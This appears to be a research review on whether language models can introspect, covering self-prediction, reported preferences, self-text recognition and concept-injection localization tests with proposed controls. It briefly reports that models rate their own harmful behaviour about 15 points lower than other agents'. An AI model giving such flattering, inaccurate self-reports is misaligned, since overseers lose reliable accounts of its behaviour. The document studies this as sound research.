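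A model's answers matched a near copy's preferences about as well as its own. The correlation between a model's answers and its own preferences never exceeded 0.25. After the researchers controlled for similarity between models, a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than another model's. They used only the 294 of 1,048 sentence pairs on which at least 5 per cent of the models disagreed, a milder version of the filter proposed for triplets. In a second experiment, they asked models which of two words better continues a text and found the same result, even with nonsense sentences that have no correct continuation.

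This is strong evidence that a self-advantage doesn't always come from privileged access, but it doesn't settle the question for triplets. Song and colleagues asked the models about English rather than about what they themselves would say. They didn't train the models to predict themselves, as Binder and colleagues had, and they acknowledge that larger closed models might do better.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive result without such training. Its test, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. A model has to predict a particular word of its answer, predict its decision in a moral dilemma, identify which of five similar questions produced one of its answers, or give clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word. On average, models did better on tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks (p = 0.021).

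Doing better than the average peer is a weak test, though. If a model predicts itself with 60 per cent accuracy and three peers predict it with 62, 55 and 45, it is more accurate than their average of 54 but less accurate than the best of them. The comparison also doesn't control for similarity, so Song and colleagues' objection applies to it.

The moral dilemmas provide a partial check on silent repetition. The model predicted, without reasoning, which side it would take after reasoning. Naphade and colleagues measured how far this prediction was from the model's reasoned choices, and how far its immediate answer was from them, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

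KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p holds the probabilities of the reasoned choices and q those of the prediction or the immediate answer. The value is 0 when p and q match. If a model takes one side in 80 per cent of its reasoned runs, a prediction of 70 per cent gives 0.026 and an even split gives 0.193. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were, so it wasn't just reporting its immediate answer. But asking for a prediction may simply make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. In Qwen3-32B, the researchers found that the request spread the model's attention over more of the prompt, and they suggest that this leads to a broader analysis.

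Other recent results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and found that each model's behaviour was as predictable to the other as to itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself, and concluded that general ability mattered at least as much. An undated research report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, describes limited success at anticipating answers and suggests that most models may compensate with some other strategy.

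By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations do, even when those models are stronger. This held for the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning first. But the other explanations came from different model families, so similarity could again account for some of the advantage.

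### Predicting how often a model does something

Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behaviour, which a model can't work out by answering a single question. One of their nine evaluations measured how often a model abandons a right answer when a user objects, separately for each school or university subject. They tested 12 model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

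| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

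When the models saw the exact questions, asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking about the model itself. The other models' answers did even better, though part of their lead may be because averaging cancels out individual errors. The leading models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models', but the comparison could have missed a small improvement.

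The study also estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular:

share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 on tests of academic knowledge, because models do poorly on the same subjects, so a failure there means little. It was much higher on customer-service tasks, where models differ more. A tester could make the same estimate for triplets before asking the model anything about itself.

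A model's predictions about itself added a little to what could be predicted from other models' behaviour, with a partial correlation of 0.12 when the model saw the questions. Some of this gain could come from the model understanding the questions better, which requires no self-knowledge.

### Reporting a preference learned in training

Plunkett and colleagues asked for the reasons behind choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat. Each agent had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher score:

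score(o) = Σ ω_i o_i

where ω_i is the weight of an attribute and o_i its value, scaled so that attributes are comparable. The models saw 50 choices per agent but never the weights. They then made new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute.

| Correlation with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
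|---|---|---|
| Reports before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that common sense about flats can't explain the reports. The figures in the last row are for agents whose correct reports the models hadn't seen. The models also couldn't produce five accurate weights by silently repeating a single choice, so they must have stored something more general about how they choose.

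The result is still not evidence of privileged access, because an observer who saw the same choices could estimate the weights by regression, as the researchers did. The models may also have learned facts about Macbeth, which they report as a reader might report a character's tastes.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately, and it did so long after it had learned to choose. Early in one training run, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, while its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. A model may therefore have preferences even if it reports them badly.

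Atkinson and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the trained weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports, compared with 0.08 in 32 matched models with inaccurate reports. If the same parts produce both the choices and the reports, a report is less likely to be right by coincidence. Comparing a model's accuracy with an outside predictor's can't show whether the same parts produce both.

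A tester could apply the same method to triplets. For example, the tester could train a model to choose as if being the same kind of animal added 30 points to a pair's similarity and matching in ability to fly added 70. Given a penguin, a sparrow and a bat, the model should choose the penguin as the odd one out, because the two birds score 30 and the two fliers score 70. The tester would train other copies on different weights, then ask each copy for its weights in a fresh conversation, without showing any triplets.

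### Two traits that fit the model and one that doesn't

In the second design, the model picks which of three descriptions of behaviour doesn't fit it. The tester first measures the model's behaviour to establish which two do. If the descriptions are "gives sources", "admits mistakes" and "insults users", almost any model will pick the last, because it is the least typical of an AI assistant.

The same shortcut gives wrong answers when a model has an unflattering trait. Blandfort and Pawar found that models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. A model that often gives in to pressure may therefore reject that description and accept a flattering but inaccurate one.

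To limit this, the tester can have people or other models rate how desirable each description is and how typical it is of AI assistants, then build triplets from descriptions with similar ratings. When close matches aren't available, the wrong description should be the most flattering of the three as often as it is the least flattering. Other models should then take the finished test, answering about the tested model. If they score as well as the tested model does, its score isn't evidence of privileged access.

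A more thorough remedy is to implant the traits. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the models could then describe the new tendency fairly accurately with no hint of it in the prompt. Song and colleagues report that, in the same work, models trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure.

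This also has less impressive explanations. Plunkett and colleagues note that training a model on risky choices may also teach it to call itself risk-seeking, without giving it any access to that tendency. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already link insecure code with descriptions of such code.

The ability also seems easy to produce but unreliable. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced such reports with very small changes to a model, including adding a single vector to its internal state. The effect was specific to one subject area, and the study suggests the model may be adopting a persona for that area. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls untrained self-reports of this kind unreliable and trains models to give better ones.

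A tester can rule out some of these explanations by giving the same odd-one-out triplet to differently trained copies of one model. Suppose the descriptions are "takes risks with money", "prefers small flats" and "writes short replies". The tester trains three copies on examples of behaviour, so that each copy has two of these traits and the opposite of the third.

| Copy | Money | Flats | Replies | Odd one out |
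|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | takes risks | small | long | "writes short replies" |
| B | takes risks | large | short | "prefers small flats" |
| C | avoids risks | small | short | "takes risks with money" |

A solver that uses only the wording picks the same description for every copy, so it is right one time in three. Every copy also trains on all three subjects, so the answer isn't simply a subject missing from its training.

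The tester should also ask each copy about a different assistant. If copy A attributes its own traits to every assistant, its answers reflect a general shift in its predictions and aren't specifically about itself.

### Two texts by the model and one by another writer

When the items are texts, a solver can pick out the odd one by its style without knowing who wrote any of them, because two texts by the same writer tend to resemble each other. Rewording the texts doesn't remove this shortcut. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text. The classifiers were about as accurate after another model had paraphrased or translated the texts. Summarizing the texts made identification harder but not impossible.

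The tester can separate the ability to notice a difference in style from the ability to recognise one's own writing by using two kinds of set. Half the sets have two texts by the tested model and one by another writer, and half have one text by the model and two by a single other writer. The model has to say which text has a different author and whether it wrote that text or the other two. A model that finds the odd text by style 80 per cent of the time but can't recognise its own writing gets both parts right only 40 per cent of the time, whether it guesses which texts are its own or always claims the pair.

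Length is another obvious cue. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) gave the model pairs of texts and asked which one it had written. It did surprisingly well at first, but in three of the four sources its texts were longer than the human ones, and it was using length to decide. Once they trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could barely tell its own texts from those of other chat models. It could still tell them from human texts, though usually less well than before.

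They also showed the model the texts one at a time. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to having written its own text than the human one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news highlights | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| BBC news summaries | 61.0 | 50.3 |
| Summaries and answers based on Wikipedia | 52.3 | 49.5 |
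| Continuations of varied texts | 65.8 | 48.5 |

The base model couldn't recognize its own texts. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model learned during chat training what its own writing is like. It did not seem to rely on how probable each text was under the model, although doing so would often have been more accurate. A tester should therefore include a baseline that picks the text to which the model gives the lowest average probability per token.

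Their base model also detected differences in length, but identified the longer text as someone else's. The chat model's use of length may therefore have reflected real knowledge that it writes at length. That would be ordinary self-knowledge rather than privileged access, because a person who had read a few of its replies could make the same guess.

Later and larger models did poorly on a harder version. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 100 texts each at two lengths, then tried to pick the author of every text from a list of the ten. They were right between 10 and 11 per cent of the time, and random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. At least 94 per cent of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40 per cent of the texts. GPT-4.1 named itself as the author of every text,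 so it was right about all of its own texts without distinguishing them from the other models' texts.

Such a test also depends on whether a model knows its own name. GPT-5 sometimes rejected "gpt-5", saying no such model had been released. When the models only had to say whether they had written a text, they were right 82 per cent of the time on short texts and 72 per cent on long ones, but always answering "no" would have been right 90 per cent of the time.

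## Asking a model which of its internal states was changed

A tester has to find out what a model chose or wrote before scoring its account of its own choices or texts. Testing reports of internal states allows more control, because the tester can change a state and so know what a correct report would be. The usual method is concept injection, in which the tester adds a vector representing a concept to the model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token at each layer.

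In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey made such vectors for 50 words. To get one for "bats" by his method, we would record the activations at one layer just before the model replies to "Tell me about bats", then subtract the average for other words. The tester adds the result at the same layer while the model works on a different prompt:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's own activation vector, v is the concept vector and α sets the strength of the injection. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued through the reply.

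He counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report describes the state correctly | The model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding | A different state would have produced a different report | The model calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training |
| Internality | The state affects the report without going through text the model has already written | The model sees that it keeps mentioning bats and infers an injection |
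| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as a state of its own before it reports it | The model writes "I am thinking about", and the injection makes "bats" the likeliest next word |

Lindsey acknowledges that he has no direct test of the last criterion. His question provides indirect evidence, because a tendency to write "bats" isn't enough to make a model answer "yes, I detect an injected thought".

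### One success in five

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in the study and now several generations old, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. A reply counted as a success only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, so their true rate of false alarms is probably below 3 per cent.

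The model usually failed to report weak injections, and strong ones dominated its replies. After an injection of "dust", for example, it claimed to see a speck of dust. In one trial with "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey injected at later layers, the model sometimes reported the thought only after it had written the word, which fails the internality criterion. Even when the model succeeded, nobody can check the details it reported, such as how intense the thought felt, and it may have made them up.

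The results also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only two of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of that concept.

### Why "yes" is weak evidence

A large change to a model's activations can disturb its answers to any question, and if the model normally answers "no", the disturbance can only push it towards "yes". Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B by tracking the log odds of "yes" against "no". A strong injection at the first layer raised the log odds by 3.19 when the question was about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when it was an unrelated question, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations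 of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

If any shift towards "yes" counts as detection, the model detected 97.3 per cent of those strong injections. But its log odds started at −3.96, and the average shift was too small to change its answer to "yes".

Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The online post *Introspection or entropy?* objects that counting answers can miss a shift. Suppose an injection adds 3 to the log odds of "yes" on every question. If a question starts at −1, the chance of "yes" rises from 27 to 88 per cent. If it starts at −10, as "Is the Earth flat?" might, the chance rises from 0.005 to 0.09 per cent, which is too small a change to notice by counting answers. A fair control question should therefore start with about the same preference for "no" as the question about the injection.

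The post compared the two kinds of question in 14 open models. The average difference between the shifts was only 0.013, but it ranged from −2.83 in one Qwen model to +4.14 in another, so a general bias explains some models much better than others. The post suggests that injection makes a model less sure of the answer it would otherwise have given, which moves the log odds towards zero. On questions where the answer is obviously "yes", such as whether the Earth is round, several models shifted towards "no", but others didn't.

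Control questions can also resemble the real one more closely. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked Qwen3-235B whether a researcher had injected a thought into another model. At many layers, it said "yes" as often as when they asked about itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed in 29 per cent of replies to feel that it had hands, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better settings, it still reported its own injections more often than it said "yes" to any of these control questions, so some of the effect remains, but it is far smaller than the raw rate.

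A model may name the injected concept without having identified it, because the vector remains active while the model writes and raises the probability of the concept's name. Once the model has written that it detects a thought about something, "bats" may simply be the most likely next word. *Introspection or entropy?* calls this concept leakage and tests for it by asking about a thought of "oceans" while injecting a vector for either that word or an unrelated one, such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models shifted significantly further towards "yes" when the two words matched.

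### Which sentence contains the injection?

A forced choice avoids both problems. The tester shows the model several sentences, injects a concept while the model processes one of them, and asks which one. This is an odd-one-out test on internal states. The model has to answer with a number, so neither a bias towards "yes" nor a leaked "bats" helps it.

*Introspection via localization*, an online post by Godet (2025), describes the basic procedure.

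1. Draw five short sentences at random from a list of 100, such as "The dog barks loudly", and draw one concept vector.
2. Tell the model that one sentence contains an injected thought.
3. Add the vector to every token of the first sentence and leave the others alone.
4. Start the model's reply with a statement that it detects the thought in sentence number, and read which number comes next.
5. Repeat with the same sentences and vector, injecting into each of the other four in turn.

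The last step controls for position, as testing every word order does for triplets. It also controls for content, so a model that always picks the sentence about the dog does no better than guessing.

The table gives each study's best result as a percentage. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used ten single words instead of sentences and allowed the answer "none".

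| Study | Choice | Guessing | Best result | Model and layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godet | One of five sentences | 20 | 98 | Gemma 3 27B, layer 18 of 62 |
| Hahami and colleagues | One of ten sentences | 10 | 88 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 2 of 32 |
| Hahami and colleagues | The stronger of two injections | 50 | 83 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 3 of 32 |
| Zou and colleagues | One of ten words, or none | 10 | 84 | Gemma 3 12B, first of 48 layers |

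These scores are far above chance, although the same Llama model's yes-or-no answers showed no sign of detection. In the strength comparison, Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into both sentences at different strengths, such as 7 and 3, and then swapped the strengths. The swap cancels out any preference for one sentence.

Accuracy depends heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. Llama's accuracy on ten sentences fell to chance or below when the injection came at layer 11 or later. Godet found that accuracy rises with strength up to a point and then falls. A tester has to search for a good combination, and should search using concepts and sentences that don't appear in the final test. The 98 per cent for Gemma is the best result from the layers tried and is based on 50 predictions, but guessing would give 20 per cent, so luck can't explain a score that high.

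Zou and colleagues chose the injection layer and strength on separate material. They tested six versions of the labels, using digits, letters or number words, each in order or shuffled. The table gives localization accuracy for two of these versions and the average of all six, then the average rate of correct "none" answers when they injected nothing.

| Model | Digits in order | Shuffled number words | Average | Correct "none" |
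|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 27.2 | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2 | 39.0 | 66.0 | 87.8 |

With shuffled digits, Llama answered "none" on only 13 per cent of the trials without an injection, so its false-alarm rate depended heavily on a detail of layout. The accuracies are also for favourable concepts, because Zou and colleagues screened a large vocabulary and drew the test concepts from the 300 that the model located best.

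The injections were very strong, with added vectors three, five or six times as long as the original activation. If the two are at right angles, adding a vector five times as long leaves a cosine of only 1/√26, or about 0.20, between the old state and the new one. Little of the original word's direction remains at that position, so finding the altered word may be no harder than finding a garbled word in a list.

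### What the other questions reveal

The injection might lead the model to choose the injected sentence whatever the question. To check this, Godet kept the procedure but asked which sentence the model preferred, and accuracy fell to chance. A commenter on the post tried more questions with Qwen 2.5 14B and found that the model chose the injected sentence at least as often when asked about abstractness as when asked about injected thoughts. Many of the vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made the sentence seem more abstract.

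Godet took this result as confirmation that the model perceives the injection. The result is explained at least as well if the injection changes how the model interprets the sentence, and the model then picks the sentence that reads strangely. Either way, the model's answer depends on an internal change that isn't in the text. It is still unclear whether the model treats that change as something about itself.

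Studies of how the model reaches its answer haven't settled this. Hahami and colleagues used a version with five sentences and injected a change at layer 2. At layer 3, all 32 attention heads (the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one) attended more to the right sentence than to any other. The answer then formed gradually, with a readout of the model's provisional answer being right 28 per cent of the time at layer 4 and 72 per cent at layer 20. Meanwhile the injected change faded, which would explain why late injections fail. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same machinery as for ordinary text.

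Zou and colleagues found that 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. When they copied gate outputs from an injection at one position and router outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router's position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate's position in 3 to 5 per cent. When they reset the gate heads to their normal values, the models mostly stopped reporting positions, even when the router heads contained information about the position.

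They argue that the model therefore doesn't translate the injection directly into the number it reports. That seems right, but a separate switch between "none" and a number needn't represent the model's own state. A model searching a list for a misspelt word might well use a similar switch.

### Internal states that the text gives away

In localization tests, the text is the same wherever the injection goes, so the text doesn't contain the answer. It may contain the answer in studies that take their answer key from unaltered activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two tasks of this second kind.

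In one study, by Ji-An and colleagues, the model reads short accounts of behaviour, such as someone telling a baby that they hated her when she cried. Each account has a label computed from the model's own activations, and the model has to predict the label of a new one. But the researchers based the labels on a direction in the activations that separated right from wrong behaviour, so a model could predict most of them by judging the behaviour, as any reader could.

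To break this link, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before computing the direction. The new direction was arbitrary but still a real feature of the activations. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. Predicting labels based on principal components did not require access to internal states either, since a simple classifier given only the input embeddings did at least as well as the model.

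In the other task, the prompt contradicts a fact that the model remembers, for example by giving Rome instead of Paris as the capital of France. The model has to predict which of three classes the internal strength of each belief falls into. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time for the remembered belief and 54 per cent for the prompted one. A classifier that saw only the input embeddings of "France" and "Rome" was right 50 and 55 per cent of the time.

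These controls show that the original successes didn't require privileged access. The models may still have it, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few examples even for a system that can read its own activations. An odd-one-out test shouldn't use three sentences chosen by their natural activations. If two of them activate a "bird" direction and the third, about a bat, doesn't, a model can pick out the third from its meaning alone.

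### Detecting an anomaly without knowing its source

Concept injection makes the internal change independent of the text. Singh and colleagues accept this, but argue that the model may only detect that something is unusual. They compare the model to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold. The program can be right every time without representing anything about its own states.

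In Lindsey's experiment, the claims "somebody altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials with an odd prompt and no injection. In the prompt, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections and rarely reported one on normal trials, as Claude had. But they also frequently labelled the odd prompts as injections. A model might choose that answer because neither option fits, so the researchers added a third option, that the prompt had been manipulated. Llama then performed near chance and favoured the injection option, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

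So these models' reports don't specifically track injections. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model could represent the content of a state correctly and still be wrong about where the state came from. People sometimes can't tell whether they remember an event or a photograph of it, but we don't conclude that they have no access to the memory.

In another experiment relevant to the question of source, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept such as "bread" while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to report its thought or to copy the sentence. All the models performed both tasks well above chance, so the injected concept hadn't replaced the text. This result is harder to explain by a general sense that something is wrong, but, as before, asking a model what it is thinking about leaves room for leakage.

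Zou and colleagues use two controls to argue against the anomaly reading. In the first, they injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. If the models were responding to any large disturbance, they should have detected these vectors too, but localization accuracy was 0.8, 6.7 and 0 per cent in the three models, and the models reported no more positions than they did without an injection. In the second control, the researchers injected nothing and put the concept's name in the list of words. The models picked it at most 11 per cent of the time.

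The comparison favours the concepts, though, because Zou and colleagues selected the concept vectors for high accuracy but used every random vector they drew. A fairer test would screen thousands of random vectors in the same way, or compare unselected random vectors with unselected concepts. Vectors of equal length may also disturb the later layers to very different degrees. The result still rules out a detector that measures only the size of the change. Zou and colleagues add that detecting an internal change counts as introspection under Lindsey's criteria even if it is anomaly detection, so the dispute is partly about what "introspection" means.

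### Detecting a change without identifying it

If a model reads the content of its state, its wrong guesses should tend to be close to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested this with 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives the rates at the best layer for each measure, averaged over injection strengths, as percentages of the replies coherent enough to score.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept |
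|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7 | 12.9 |

The models reported no injections in the control trials, although there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21 per cent of Llama's. Qwen's other wrong guesses were also more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, as if it were giving a default answer.

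Lederman and Mahowald also tried to change detection and naming separately. When they put the concept's name into an earlier reply by the model, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the reply began, correct naming dropped sharply. Both results suggest these models detect a change and then get the name in another way, often through leakage.

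The replies in Lindsey's 20 per cent, which report an injection and name it correctly, may therefore combine real detection with a leaked name, so detection and naming need separate scores.

A separate attempt to reproduce the Claude result on Llama 3.1 405B failed. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, immediately reported the injection, and named the concept. None of the 400 trials met this standard, and there were no false alarms in 80 controls. The model didn't mention the concept after weak injections, and after strong ones it mentioned the concept in otherwise incoherent text.

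The null result is more consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's findings than it first appears. The main trials used injections at layer 84, and further trials at layers 70, 90 and 100 did no better. Lederman and Mahowald also found little detection or correct naming at such depths. In their tests, Llama did best at layer 30, and its lowest rates were 4.3 per cent for detection, at layer 70, and 0.7 per cent for correct naming, at layer 80. The failed attempt also used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model. It is weak evidence that Llama can't detect injections at all, though it is good evidence that Claude's best settings don't carry over to another large model.

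### Information that doesn't reach the report

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters could report changes to their computation while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions. The changes included scaling and replacing activations, mainly at layer 16, but not injecting concepts. Each altered run had a matching sham run in which nothing changed.

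Ferrara scored the reports with AUROC, the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection score than a sham run, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(altered > sham) + ½ P(altered = sham)

For yes-or-no answers, the score is ½ + (H − F)/2, where H is the share of "yes" answers on altered runs and F is the share on sham runs. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0.5. A model that answers "yes" on 20 per cent of altered runs and on no sham runs would score 0.60.

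Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, the score was 0.5007, and Ferrara could rule out an advantage over chance of more than 0.0015. However, a simple classifier trained on the activations at layer 16 recognized altered runs with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0 per cent in Mistral-7B. A copy of Qwen trained on 400 changes also gave the right answer on all 100 runs with new changes and all 100 sham runs, which shows that the task was possible and that the test could detect success.

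Untrained Qwen gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence in that answer was lower on altered runs and separated them from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. A tester who recorded only the answer would have missed this difference, which is another reason to use a graded score or a forced choice.

The null result applies less broadly than its sample size suggests, because the large sample came from two models and some of the others gave many unusable replies. Ferrara also changed internal states only at layer 8 or later, while Hahami and colleagues found accurate localization almost entirely at earlier layers, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

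### Controls for a test of internal states

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Sham trials with no injection | The model reports a change whatever happens |
| Random vectors of the same length | Any change of that size produces the answer |
| Random vectors with the same effect on the output | Any equally disruptive change produces the answer |
| The same concept placed in the text | The model responds to the concept wherever it comes from |
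| An observer that sees only the input | The text gives away the answer |
| Unrelated questions during the injection | The injection shifts answers in general |
| Concepts held out from the choice of settings | The result holds only for selected concepts |

The two kinds of random vector can give different results. A random direction often disturbs a model less than a concept vector of the same length, so Ferrara adjusted its strength to change the model's next-word probabilities by the same amount. This worked for Qwen, where the measured changes were 0.231 and 0.234, but for Mistral the random vector had about 40 per cent more effect than intended. A tester should report both figures.

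In a localization test, the observer that sees only the input should score exactly at chance, because the input doesn't vary with the injection. A higher score means the test design is flawed. If the model writes anything before it answers, a second observer should see that text too, for the same reason that tests of self-prediction need outside predictors.

Unrelated questions should have the same form as the real one. In a localization test, the tester can ask which sentence is the most abstract, the most surprising or the worst written. If the model picks the injected sentence for every question, it has found a sentence that stands out, and the question about injected thoughts adds little. Sham trials also help, because they show which sentence the model prefers when nothing was injected.

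### An odd one out among injected concepts

Even with all these controls, a localization test can't show that a model knows what the tester injected, but a harder triplet can. The tester takes three neutral sentences and injects "penguin" into one, "sparrow" into another and "bat" into the third, with equal effects on the output. The tester then asks the model which sentence contains the thought about a different kind of animal. All three sentences contain an anomaly, so a model that only detects anomalies gets one in three right.

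The tester should run all six assignments of concepts to sentences, which puts the bat in each sentence twice. The bat vector might still stand out for a reason unrelated to its meaning. To control for that, the tester can add triplets such as bat, whale and sparrow, where the sparrow is the odd one out instead of the bat. Leakage is less of a problem than in a naming test, because raising the probability of the word "bat" doesn't favour any sentence number.

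A right answer could still come from distances between the injected vectors, so the test needs conflict items like any other odd-one-out test. The model might also read the altered sentence as if it mentioned a bat. Asking it to copy the sentences in separate runs, as Lindsey did, would show whether it can separate the injected concept from the text. The open models that couldn't tell "oceans" from "masquerades" would probably score close to one in three. A much higher score would show that a model is sensitive to what the tester injected as well as where.
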